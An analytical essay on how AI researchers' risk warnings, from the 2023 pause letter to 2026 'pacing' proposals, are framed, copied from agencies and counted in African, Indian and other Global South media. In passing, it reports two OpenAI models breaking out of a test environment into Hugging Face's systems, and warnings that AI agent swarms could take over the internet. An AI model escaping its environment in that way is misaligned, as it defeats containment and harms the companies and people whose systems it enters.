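# How AI Researchers' Risk Warnings Are Carried and Changed in African and Global South Media

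## The researchers' warnings and the meaning of framing

Since 2023, groups of leading researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have publicly warned that the systems they study and build could slip out of human control, and that in the worst case everybody could die. Most of these warnings are short open letters in English, published by American organisations or the staff of American companies. A reader in Lagos, Nairobi or Dhaka usually hears of them second-hand, through a news report, a blog or a video. Somebody has already chosen what to put in the headline, what to place further down and what to leave out.

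The warnings concern *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. An *extinction warning* is a public statement that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all people, or permanently end human control of the future. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Only some of the best-known letters are extinction warnings in this sense, and the difference is easy to miss because several people signed both kinds.

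### From a pause to "pacing"

The first of the letters, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March. The institute is a US-based non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of AI. The letter's signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable by outsiders, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

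When Fortune (2023) reported on the letter on 29 March, it had more than 1,100 signers, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's most prominent scientists, also signed. By 5 May the count had reached 27,565. The institute's selection of notable signers includes a few from Africa, such as Johann Rohwer, a systems biologist at Stellenbosch University in South Africa.

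The open letter calling for a pause makes a cautious claim. It presents the frightening possibilities as questions: whether to automate away all the jobs, whether to build nonhuman minds that might replace us, whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". Signing a question commits a person to little more than the view that the possibility deserves an answer. The word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter. The signers also wrote that they did not want AI research to stop. The organisers still had to repeat this nine days later in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), explaining that the pause would not affect research in general or products already on the market. Silicon Valley did not heed the call to pause, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) later put it.

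On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). More than 350 people signed it, according to Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign.

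This is a claim about priority, with no probability, date or proposed remedy. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which the organisers wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the sentence was meant to "open up discussion". Keeping the text short presumably also allowed people who would never have agreed on a policy to sign it together.

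The organisers themselves were the first to reword the statement, when the center headed its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signers had agreed that reducing the risk from AI should rank beside reducing other dangers such as nuclear war. The headline makes the stronger claim that the dangers themselves are similar in scale, and any editor who copied it was copying the source faithfully.

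On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a much stronger demand than before. The signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed again, joined by a mix of people that no earlier AI letter had drawn, including Prince Harry, former Irish president Mary Robinson and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* noted that two eminent Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, also signed.

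O'Brien (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, called the statement's conditional prohibition a ban. Russell, a leading signer, rejected that word in a comment that the institute published with the statement, calling the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describing it as a demand for adequate safety measures. But Max Tegmark, the institute's president and an organiser of the statement, used it in the same announcement, saying that experts "want to ban it".

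The announcement's list of worries begins with economic displacement, continues through lost freedoms and national security, and ends with human extinction. But the Indian trade site Storyboard18 put extinction in the headline of its report, *Prince Harry, Meghan join global call to ban 'superintelligent' AI* (2025), with the words "over human extinction fears."

The institute released a poll alongside the statement. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of US adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed and another 34% would accept it only after confirmation that people can make it safe and control it. Transformer discloses that the institute donates to its publisher. The poll sampled only Americans, so it doesn't measure opinion in Kenya or Indonesia, though readers can easily take "the public" in a headline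 to mean people everywhere.

By July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that AI might soon automate AI research. It describes "a real risk" that capabilities would then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. This is an imprecise claim about probability, since it presents the danger as more than conceivable but gives no figure. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Because the number of signers kept rising, accurate reports from the same week give different totals.

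They made the modest request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow frontier AI development, arguing that the world "may need the option to buy time". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, made clear that they were not yet asking any company to slow down. The timing added urgency to the request, because OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

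Even people who fear extinction disagree about that careful wording. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought it masterly because a person could sign without endorsing a slowdown now or any particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in criticism quoted in the same post, called it "softpedaling". He argued that the public can take a phrase like "emerging risks" to mean hacking incidents, while the signers are thinking of humanity's replacement. If he is right, a journalist who reports only security worries reads the statement as most people would but misses what many signers meant. Some signers were blunter in their personal comments beneath the statement, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that people must coordinate to slow a "deadly race" in order "to survive".

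Amodei went further than the joint text on 12 September, calling for slower progress now in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Unlike the letters, the essay gives a timeframe. Pointing to the Hugging Face incident, Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The essay proposes three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace, with government help. Then democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones.

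None of this amounts to a pause. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, since models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law for companies at the frontier. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the law's five parts: risk assessments from the start of training, compulsory outside testing with power to block a model, the embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build the next, and a ban on new capabilities without matching gains in safety.

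Altman and Musk welcomed the September essay. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers had mixed reactions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race is dangerous but asked why the industry should police itself when the man proposing the rules runs the company that is winning. This question also matters for reporting, because journalists can present the same essay as a story about a danger or about a businessman's interests.

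Between March 2023 and November 2026, the demand changed from a six-month pause to no specific remedy, then to a conditional prohibition, then to tools for later use, and finally to an immediate slowdown. Headlines can easily blur these differences, as coverage of the July statement shows. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN text on the site of a North Carolina television station, presented a call for preparation as a demand for a slowdown now. Distance from Silicon Valley does not by itself make a report less accurate, since the Moroccan site Le360 described the statement more accurately. Its *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) says the tools are for use "if future risks require it".

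### Frame, agenda-setting and agency copy

Suppose a professor tells a conference in Kigali that advanced AI might escape human control and kill everyone, and that governments should agree limits on it first. One newspaper could accurately run the headline "AI could wipe out humanity, professor warns", and another could just as accurately run "Professor urges governments to agree limits on AI".

They differ in their *frame*, the choice of what a report makes prominent: the problem, its cause, who is to blame and what should be done. The first editor led with the problem and the second with the remedy. Both also chose not to name a cause or a culprit. "Companies race to build AI that could kill us" would have fitted many such speeches and blamed the companies.

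*Agenda-setting* is the effect of news on which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. If both papers cover the story for a week, their readers may come to rank AI equally high among the country's concerns, while one group thinks of catastrophe and the other of treaties. Coverage therefore does not necessarily build support for *international safety governance*, meaning agreements, institutions and joint standards between states that are meant to limit dangers from frontier AI. People can decide that AI is enormously important and conclude that their country needs more of it.

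Many editors never make the choice themselves because they print *agency copy*, text written by a news agency such as AFP or Reuters, with little or no change. In October 2025, Arab News' *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest*, from Saudi Arabia, and RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025), from Hong Kong, opened with the same sentence, in which more than 700 people "called for an end to the development" of AI that could outsmart humans. The opening of Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban*, from Turkey, differs by a couple of added names. The Arab News report has a Paris dateline, so the common source was probably AFP. All three outlets gave the conditions on the prohibition only in the second sentence, because one agency writer had put them there. Each outlet wrote its own headline, and RTHK's "urge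 caution" is far milder than Daily Sabah's "ban".

Outlets can also change the frame without changing the agency's text. Singapore's Straits Times ran a Reuters report on the November essay, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The Reuters journalists pointed out that Anthropic had adopted a 14-day waiting period after Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and they mentioned researchers' warnings of an existential threat. The paper added a three-point summary above the report, labelled as AI-generated, that omits both points. Readers who stopped at the summary saw a careful company and missed that it had fallen short of its own chief executive's advice.

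News agency reports complicate frame counts. If twenty newspapers print the same AFP report, a researcher will count its frame twenty times, though only AFP's newsroom chose it. The count reflects what was available to readers, but it is weak evidence of what the twenty editors believed about AI.

### From a statement to a government's position

"Global South" is a loose name for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. It covers India, which has a large technology industry, as well as countries where much of the population is offline, so newspapers in these countries may cover AI differently. Some places are hard to classify. Saudi Arabia is in one of these regions but has a high income. Singapore and Hong Kong are also rich, and their outlets appear above only as examples of how agency copy is used. Africa gets the most attention below because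 it has the largest number of direct studies of how its media report AI. Findings from Nigeria or South Africa may not hold in Brazil or Bangladesh.

A warning reaches a government in one of these countries through a chain of people, each of whom can alter it. Researchers publish a statement. An agency journalist turns it into a few hundred words, or a video maker retells it. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, whose creators claim more than 300 million subscribers, asks viewers to back "a global slowdown through international agreements". A local editor then prints, trims, rewrites or ignores the story. Readers may come away afraid, or resolved to learn new skills. Some readers are officials or their advisers, and they draft the policy document, usually a national AI strategy. Diplomats then take a position abroad based on that document, or on other interests altogether. World leaders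 spoke up at the United Nations in September 2026, and Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed their calls for pacing, coordination and capacity-building while asking for practical solutions. A few days later Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, responded to "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", a joint statement by heads of state.

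Warnings can also reach officials without passing through the press. An official in Abuja can read the original letter online, and a minister can hear Bengio speak at a summit. So when a strategy mentions loss of control, the idea did not necessarily come from the press. Fewer messages go in the other direction. One route is Team Human's form, which accepts signatures from Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and most other countries. The Center for AI Safety will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

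## Who writes the AI news that African readers see

An article about AI on a Ghanaian news site may come from a local reporter, a French news agency, a company's publicity department or a gadget blog on another continent. In *AI Hype Through an African Lens*, Nkoala, Matsilele and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this mix. The four media researchers, three of them at South African universities, collected online articles about AI from 26 African countries and recorded who wrote them. The articles date from June 2022 to December 2023, a period that includes the launch of ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement, but none of the later calls for a prohibition or a slowdown.

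### From 44,572 addresses to 724 articles

The researchers started with CivicSignal, the research programme of the African civic-technology network Code for Africa. Its search tool covers more than 50,000 sources, including online news sites and blogs. Their search of the African collections returned 44,572 web addresses, from which they kept the 7,699 articles with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the headline.

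The headline rule makes it likely that AI is the main subject of each article, but it also excludes some relevant ones. It would exclude articles headlined "Schools ban ChatGPT" or "Tech leaders demand six-month pause", though the second would suit a story about the 2023 letter.

South Africa and Nigeria supplied 73% of the 7,699 articles. To keep these two countries from dominating the sample, the researchers planned to draw 100 articles at random from each of the six countries with the most articles, and to keep every article from the remaining twenty. Their table of sampled articles differs slightly from this plan, listing 100 each for South Africa and Nigeria, 89 for Ghana, 85 for Libya, 80 for Kenya and all 146 of Uganda's. Of the 948 articles sampled, 224 had dead links or inaccessible text, leaving 724 to analyse.

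Nkoala and colleagues describe the 26 countries as Anglophone, though the list includes Mali, Chad, Burkina Faso and Morocco. It is safer to describe the sample as mostly English text from websites that CivicSignal links to an African country. CivicSignal had no relevant collection for Côte d'Ivoire, and its collections for Mozambique and Madagascar returned nothing. The researchers recommend further work on French, Portuguese and Arabic news and on reporting in African languages. The study does not cover radio or television, which reach many people who never open a news site.

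The count also gives every article equal weight, regardless of how many people read it. The researchers suggest that platform algorithms help agency and business stories dominate African news feeds. This is plausible, but they collected no data on what those feeds contained.

### Do Western authors dominate?

The researchers sorted the articles by the name of the author or organisation and by the kind of author. These are the main shares they report.

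| By name | Share of the 724 articles | By kind of author | Share of the 724 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFP | 15% | African journalists, news entities and content creators | 29% |
| Research Snipers | 13% | Western-based news entities | 21% |
| Press releases | 9% | Asian-based news entities | 12% |
| Reuters | 6% | Various, including politicians and lawyers | 9% |
| BBC | 2% | Western journalists | 5% |
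| CNN | 1% | Researchers | 4% |
| | | African-based news entities | 4% |

AFP is the largest single supplier, with about 109 articles. Research Snipers, a news website about technology, phones and gadgets, comes second with about 94. The researchers removed only duplicate web addresses, so the 109 articles could be copies of a much smaller number of AFP reports.

Nkoala and colleagues conclude in their abstract that "Western authors dominate coverage", and later write that Western voices outnumber African journalists, but their own categories don't support this. Western news entities and Western journalists together wrote 26% of the articles, while African journalists and creators wrote 29%. The African share might be as high as 33%, since it is unclear whether the 29% already includes the separate 4% for African-based news entities. Adding the Asian entities to the Western ones gives 38%,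 so foreign authors do outnumber African ones, but a large part of that foreign share is Asian rather than Western.

The original claim could still be right if every press release came from a Western company, because the Western share would then rise to 35%, which is more than either version of the African share. The researchers don't report where the companies were from, but some were presumably African banks, telecoms firms and start-ups.

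The two ways of sorting are also inconsistent. AFP, Reuters, the BBC and CNN add up to 24%, but all Western-based news entities have only 21%, and rounding can't explain a gap that large. Perhaps the researchers filed some agency reports under the name of the individual journalist. Research Snipers probably makes up most of the Asian category, although its 13% share is slightly larger than the whole category's. If so, the "Asian" share of African AI news comes mostly from one gadget site.

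The same four academics used more careful wording in their summary for general readers, allAfrica's *Hype and Western Values Are Shaping AI Reporting in Africa*. They write that Western news entities and journalists "had a considerable influence", which the figures support.

They support less about how Western authors cover the subject. The abstract also states that these authors consistently concentrate on AI's technical and economic aspects. Showing that this is a Western habit would require comparing articles by Western and African authors, which the researchers leave to future research. A byline is also a poor guide to perspective. AFP has a large presence in Africa, so an article under its name may be the work of a reporter in Nairobi or Lagos, while one with a local byline can be a lightly rewritten company announcement.

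The printed shares of articles by newspaper section add up to 119%. Technology sections carried 36%, general news 24%, business 19% and "other" 21%, with smaller sections making up the rest. Without "other", the total is 98%, so the 21% may be a misprint for 2%. The researchers may instead have counted some articles under two sections. Either way, technology is the largest section, but its share is well short of the "majority" the researchers claim.

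The general pattern is still believable, because Susan Brokensha, in a 2020 study of South African online news that the researchers cite, had already found that business, finance and the economy was the most common topic in AI coverage. But we can learn little from a section label about how an outlet handles a warning, since an editor could easily put "AI could wipe out humanity, professor warns" on the technology page.

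The 4% for researchers refers only to authors, and scientists mostly appear in the news because a journalist quotes them. Fifty of these articles could rely mainly on quotes from Geoffrey Hinton without raising that figure. The category also doesn't separate African researchers from foreign ones. Nkoala and colleagues take the 4% as a sign that people who work on AI in Africa go largely unheard, but finding out whose warnings reach readers would require counting the people quoted.

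The study has only indirect evidence about who is quoted. Its list of the sixty most frequent words includes "he" and "his" but no feminine pronoun. Since "he" in a news report often refers to the person quoted, this is a rough sign that most of the people quoted were men. The list also includes "Google", "Microsoft" and "ChatGPT". The researchers found that "Africa" and "African" were scarce, and they worry that the coverage ignores local needs. That inference is weaker than the one about men, because a Kenyan reporter writing for Kenyans would normally write "Kenya", and with 26 countries in the sample, no single country's name is likely to rank high.

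Finally, the team read the articles for tone. Three members separately coded a subset and settled their disagreements by discussion. The team describes optimistic, fearful and pragmatic articles and judges optimism the strongest tone, but gives no counts. In its summary for allAfrica, the team describes employment as "largely missing" from the coverage, although the paper quotes articles about job losses and a "bloodbath". Without counts, it is hard to know which description to trust.

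Two of their examples of fearful language are "growing dangers", from Zambia24, and "quite scary", from Uganda's Nile Post, both dated 2 May 2023. Hinton's departure from Google had become public the day before, and he had just told the BBC that some of the dangers of chatbots were "quite scary". So the Nile Post was probably repeating the words of a scientist in Canada, as reported by a broadcaster in London, though the phrase counts as Ugandan in their study of African media language.

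### What weighting by country would change

Capping the number of articles from the big countries was reasonable for a study of the whole continent, because otherwise the results would mostly have described South Africa and Nigeria. But the cap means that the percentages don't describe the full pool of 7,699 articles from which the sample was drawn. South Africa and Nigeria supplied 73% of the pool but only 21% of the sample. The sample included about one in 28 of the South African articles and all of the Ugandan ones.

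Estimating AFP's share of the whole pool requires calculating its share in each country and weighting that by the country's share of the pool. Nkoala and colleagues don't publish the figures by country, but a made-up example shows how much they could matter. In this example, South Africa and Nigeria form one block, the other 24 countries form another, and dead links are equally common in both.

If AFP wrote only 5% of the South African and Nigerian articles, it must have written almost 18% of the articles from elsewhere to reach 15% of the sample. Weighted by the size of the pool, its share is then 0.73 × 5% plus 0.27 × 18%, or between 8% and 9%. If AFP instead wrote 30% of the South African and Nigerian articles, its share elsewhere must be 11%, and its weighted share is about 25%. The published 15% is compatible with both, so it would be shortsighted to settle on one, but the lower weighted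 share seems more likely because the biggest media markets can probably afford more reporters of their own.

The figure for Research Snipers is even less reliable. The researchers name only one of its articles, a piece about AI in property-market analysis that appeared on the website of Libya's Tripoli Post in June 2023. The Tripoli Post, a weekly newspaper, seems to have stopped publishing in early 2016. Somebody was probably filling its website with outside material, which few Libyans are likely to have read.

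This one site can't explain the whole 13%, because the sample contained at most 85 Libyan articles and Research Snipers wrote about 94. At least nine must have come from other countries. Libya could still account for most of the 94, in which case the 13% greatly overstates Research Snipers' share of the pool. If all 85 Libyan articles came from Research Snipers, they would represent the 116 Libyan articles in the pool, only 1.5% of the total. The other nine would add almost nothing if they were Ugandan and perhaps four percentage points if they were South African. Research Snipers would then have written between about 2% and 6% of the pool.

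The database shows other signs of including pages that few people would call African news. The researchers' example from Burkina Faso comes from a source named "Terminus Connected TV and Audio Advertising Overview", which looks like marketing material. Such pages matter most for countries with few articles, because the researchers kept everything from those countries, including all three articles from Burkina Faso.

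AFP is important even apart from oddities like these. It was the largest supplier in a sample that leans towards smaller countries, and its reports reached places such as South Sudan, where the search found only four suitable articles. AFP also covers the warnings' opponents. Ghana's Yen, for example, ran an AFP report on critics of the 2023 pause letter.

### Media accounts on X

News organisations also carry AI news on social media. A study by the research group SimPPL for the German broadcaster DW covered posts on X in five countries from July to December 2025. Media organisations made up 17% of the African accounts but wrote 54% of the posts, so the average media account posted nearly six times as much as the average non-media account. Most of these posts relayed announcements.

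This evidence is more recent than the evidence from news sites, and it shows the same pattern. A few organisations write most of the posts, and they mostly pass on other people's announcements. Their followers may still get most of their AI news elsewhere, since post counts don't measure readership, and one post by a popular comedian may reach more people than a month of a newspaper's links.

SimPPL's researchers collected the posts with 151 search phrases, so the data leave out any post that contains none of them. People can talk about machines killing everybody without using any term a researcher would think of, and they may do so in Hausa, Swahili or Pidgin. The study is therefore useful evidence on who relays AI announcements, but a low count of posts about extinction would be weak evidence that Africans on X ignore the subject. X users are also an unusual group in countries where many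 people have no internet access.

### Why newsrooms use outside copy

The basic reason is cost. A newspaper that subscribes to a news agency can print the agency's report on a new open letter within minutes at almost no extra cost. To write its own, it needs a reporter who knows what frontier AI is, can reach the signers or a local expert, and has a day to spare. A press release is cheaper than either, because the company that benefits from the story has paid for the writing.

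Interviews with African journalists fit this explanation. *AI in the media Kenya and South Africa* (2026), a study by DW Akademie (DW's media-development arm) and the Centre for Information Integrity in Africa, examined AI coverage in the two countries and included interviews with the people who produce it. It found that a lack of resources, overstretched newsrooms and competition from other stories held back specialised reporting on AI. The journalists admitted that many of their stories reacted to events instead of starting from their own questions.

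Reporters also said that editors resisted their proposals for stories about AI and technology. DW Akademie speculates that fear of losing media jobs to AI may be part of the reason. Makwambeni, Matsilele and Bulani (2023), cited by Nkoala and colleagues, found that journalists in South African community newsrooms did worry about job losses, especially where money was short, though they also hoped AI would take over dull tasks. Editors may also doubt that readers will care.

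Open letters suit reactive reporting because the letter supplies the event, the famous names and the quotations, and an agency supplies the text. Adding a local angle usually takes more work. A Kenyan reporter could ask whether the government in Nairobi would support the limits the signers want, or whether any Kenyan scientist agrees with them. DW Akademie makes a similar recommendation for covering the regulation of AI and social media, suggesting that journalists could use precedents from countries such as Australia to develop local stories.

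Companies benefit when nobody has time for this. According to DW Akademie, AI reporting in the two countries often adopts the framing of technology vendors, who have an interest in one-sidedly optimistic coverage, and harmful side effects often go unreported unless somebody investigates. One example in the study is a journalist's investigation of surveillance cameras. Nkoala and colleagues identified 9% of articles as press releases. That figure probably underestimates the vendors' influence, because it leaves out announcements that reporters rewrote under their own names.

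Some press releases carry warnings, as the one for the extinction statement did. But companies with products to sell send out far more of them than organisations worried about extinction do, so a newsroom that depends on press releases will probably hear much more about new tools than about the risk of losing control of AI.

Reporters' limited knowledge of AI is a separate problem from a lack of money. An opinion piece in South Africa's Daily Maverick (2025) argues that too many reporters treat AI as a "technology story" about new capabilities and breakthroughs, when they should ask who controls the systems and how AI will affect ordinary Africans. DW Akademie similarly found that mainstream media rarely examine the geopolitics of AI. A reporter who sees only a technology story can easily miss that the signers of the researchers' warnings wanted governments to act.

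DW Akademie recommends training for journalists, designed in Africa, and more investment in newsrooms. It provides media training itself, so it has an interest in recommending more training. Training would help with the knowledge gap, but a well-trained reporter with five stories to file by evening will still use the AFP version.

The interviews don't measure how much agency copy Kenyan and South African outlets print, so the link between limited resources and reliance on agencies is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The problem is probably worse elsewhere in Africa. Nkoala and colleagues found 2,849 suitable articles from South Africa and 598 from Kenya, but only eleven from Malawi and three from Sierra Leone. If journalists in two of the continent's busier media markets lack the time to report on AI properly, a small newsroom in Freetown is unlikely to have more time.

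Aggregators, websites that republish other people's material, bring outside copy to more readers. allAfrica publishes around 600 reports a day from more than 90 news organisations and over 500 other institutions and individuals, including governments. It has no legal right to edit or correct reports published under another publisher's name. If that publisher has described a conditional prohibition as an outright ban, allAfrica's readers see the same description.

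## How much coverage goes to extinction and how much to other risks

Several teams have counted what outlets in Africa, India and elsewhere publish about the dangers of AI. In one count covering 27 countries, extinction and similar catastrophes were a minor theme in every region and rarest in Africa.

### From an article to a percentage

Researchers use *content analysis* to measure how much coverage each AI risk gets. They collect articles about AI, sort the harms each article mentions into categories, and count how many articles mention each category. A risk's *prevalence* is the share of articles in the sample that mention it.

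Researchers make most of their judgements before they start counting articles. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, of Northwestern University and the University of Amsterdam, searched a large database of online news for 40 terms connected with AI. They looked for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. After removing aggregators and press-release sites, they had 178,172 web addresses. They could retrieve the text of only 31,252, because the other pages had disappeared or were behind paywalls or sign-up forms.

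GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, did most of the reading. It picked out 20,935 articles that described an effect of an AI system, then summarised each negative effect in one sentence. This yielded 36,793 harm summaries from 12,385 articles, about three per article. The model then sorted the harms into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks.

The researchers compared the model's labels for 300 harms with their own and got an F1 score of 0.90. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the items that belong in a category and wrongly includes few others. They also read 50 of the summarised articles and were satisfied with 48.

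All their percentages are shares of the 12,385 articles that report at least one harm, only 40% of the articles they retrieved. For example, the AI safety and system failures category appears in 19% of the harm-reporting articles across the six countries but in less than 8% of all the AI articles. Someone who reads all of a site's AI coverage will therefore encounter each risk much less often than the published percentages suggest.

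Prevalence also doesn't measure how prominently an article covers a risk. A front-page interview with Geoffrey Hinton about human extinction counts the same as a report on chip exports that mentions extinction in its last paragraph.

### Existential risk in 27 countries

The same three researchers also carried out the wider study, which covered countries in Asia, Africa, Europe, the Middle East, North America and Oceania. They analysed 16,312 articles from 2022 to 2024 that reported negative effects of AI. This time they put existential risks in a separate category, so this study is more useful than the other for tracing extinction warnings.

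Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of the articles, or about 1,180. They ranked fifth of six categories, behind societal, legal and rights-related, content safety, and cognitive risks, and ahead of environmental risks. The share was about 9% in Europe and the Middle East. It was lowest in Africa, where 55.6% of the articles mentioned societal risks.

If articles that report harm were as common in this sample as in the six-country one, existential risks would appear in only about 3% of all AI articles. This estimate is rough, but it better reflects what an ordinary reader sees.

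Part of the gap between the African figures comes from how the researchers defined the categories. "Societal risks" is much broader than "existential risks", and a broader category will almost always include more coverage. The gap therefore doesn't show that African editors found unemployment, for example, many times more newsworthy than extinction. But the categories are the same for every region, so their breadth can't explain why Africa has the lowest share of coverage about existential risks.

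Classification errors might affect the regional totals. The study's automated sorting had an F1 score of only 0.60. If the errors split evenly, 40 of every 100 items placed in a category don't belong there, and 40 of every 100 that do belong are missing. The two kinds of error can cancel out in a total, but there is no reason to expect that in every region. The score covers all categories together, and the model may have done better on existential risks because "extinction" is an easy word to spot.

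Articles wrongly placed in a category distort its measured share most when the category is rare. Suppose 5% of articles really mention existential risks and the model wrongly adds 2% of the rest. The measured share rises to almost 7%, and more than a quarter of the articles in the category are mistakes. Errors of this size could produce a gap of a few percentage points between Africa and Europe if the model made them more often with European articles.

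Another reason for caution is that the sorting instructions Allaham and colleagues printed with the six-country study don't list the MIT categories they describe in the text. The instructions list 32 other labels, and define the one for existential threats as inequalities in access to AI, with a focus on fairness, accountability and transparency. The label "ethical impact" has almost the same definition, which somebody probably pasted under existential threats by mistake.

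It isn't clear whether the researchers also used these instructions for the 27-country study. If they did, GPT-4o may have classified coverage by the label rather than the definition, which would have been sensible. But it may also have classified some complaints about unequal access to AI as existential threats, which would make the true share of extinction coverage even lower than 7%.

None of these problems would change the main result. Even if the model had missed half of the articles about existential risk, the true share would be under 15%. The finding that Africa comes last is plausible but much less certain.

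### South Africa and India

The six-country study sorts articles more reliably and gives separate figures for two Global South countries. The table shows the share of articles reporting harm that mention each category, with the United States for comparison. The columns total more than 100% because one article can mention several kinds of harm.

| Risk category in the study by Allaham and colleagues | South Africa (206 articles) | India (1,255 articles) | United States (7,983 articles) |
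|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 44.7% | 28.9% | 37.4% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 32.5% | 34.6% | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.3% | 15.5% | 20.2% |
| Misinformation | 18.9% | 16.4% | 19.5% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 18.4% | 14.8% | 20.1% |
| Privacy and security | 15.0% | 15.9% | 14.4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 8.3% | 8.2% | 9.2% |

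South African outlets wrote most often about socioeconomic and environmental harms, such as inequality, lost or worse jobs, the concentration of power and the energy use of data centres. Indian outlets wrote most often about misuse, such as fraud, deepfakes, cyberattacks and propaganda.

A warning about loss of control would normally fall under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that appears in 38 of the 206 South African articles and 186 of the 1,255 Indian ones. With so few South African articles, chance could easily produce a difference of this size between the two countries. The South African share is close to the American one, so South Africans might read about loss of control nearly as often as Americans do.

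The category is too mixed to support that. It includes AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes and systems with capabilities that could cause mass harm, but also unreliable systems, systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI systems that might be sentient. The MIT catalogue seems to group risks by where the problem starts. A driverless car that fails to see a pedestrian and a superintelligence that disempowers humanity are both problems with the system itself, whereas a scam is a problem with the person using it. This grouping helps somebody assessing a product work out what to fix, but it puts everyday failures in the same category as human extinction.

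In the study's American examples from this category, left-leaning outlets complained that ChatGPT lacks "a real moral compass" and has guardrails that users can easily break, while right-leaning outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind. Allaham and colleagues published totals only for the seven broad categories, so their tables don't show how many of the 38 South African articles are about chatbot flaws like these and how many are about extinction.

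South African coverage of extinction could also be higher than 18.4%, because the scheme puts some extinction warnings in other categories. An article about terrorists using AI to design a pandemic goes under malicious actors. Complaints that companies are racing each other and cutting corners, or that governments are failing to regulate them, go under socioeconomic harms. Warnings about people handing over key decisions to machines go under human-computer interaction. A long report on *Pacing the Frontier*, the 2026 statement by AI company employees, could easily cover three of these topics.

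The much larger gap in socioeconomic harms, 44.7% against 28.9%, is too big to be chance, but it may have little to do with differences between South Africa and India. Daily Maverick published 72% of the South African articles (148 of 206), and the Times of India and NDTV published 76% of the Indian articles, so the comparison is largely between one South African site and two Indian sites.

Daily Maverick's editorial taste alone could explain the entire difference between South Africa and India. If the other South African outlets mentioned socioeconomic harms only as often as the Indian outlets did, Daily Maverick would have to mention them in about half of its articles to produce that difference. That rate would not be unusual for a site with a strong interest in politics and inequality.

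The length or depth of the articles may also matter. GPT-4o found 3.1 harms per article in South Africa and 2.6 in India, and an article that lists more harms is more likely to fall into any given category. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the South African figure may reflect the importance of social justice in African countries, but they acknowledge that they lack the local expertise to interpret such results, so it seems wiser not to rely on this explanation.

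The missing articles could bias the results in either direction. Paywalled newspapers may employ more specialist technology reporters, who would be more likely to cover the details of an open letter, but free sites may depend more on agency copy, which carried the letters prominently. The English-only rule leaves out the Hindi, Tamil and Bengali press in India and South African news in Zulu, Xhosa and Afrikaans. In India especially, four English-language sites are a very small share of what people read.

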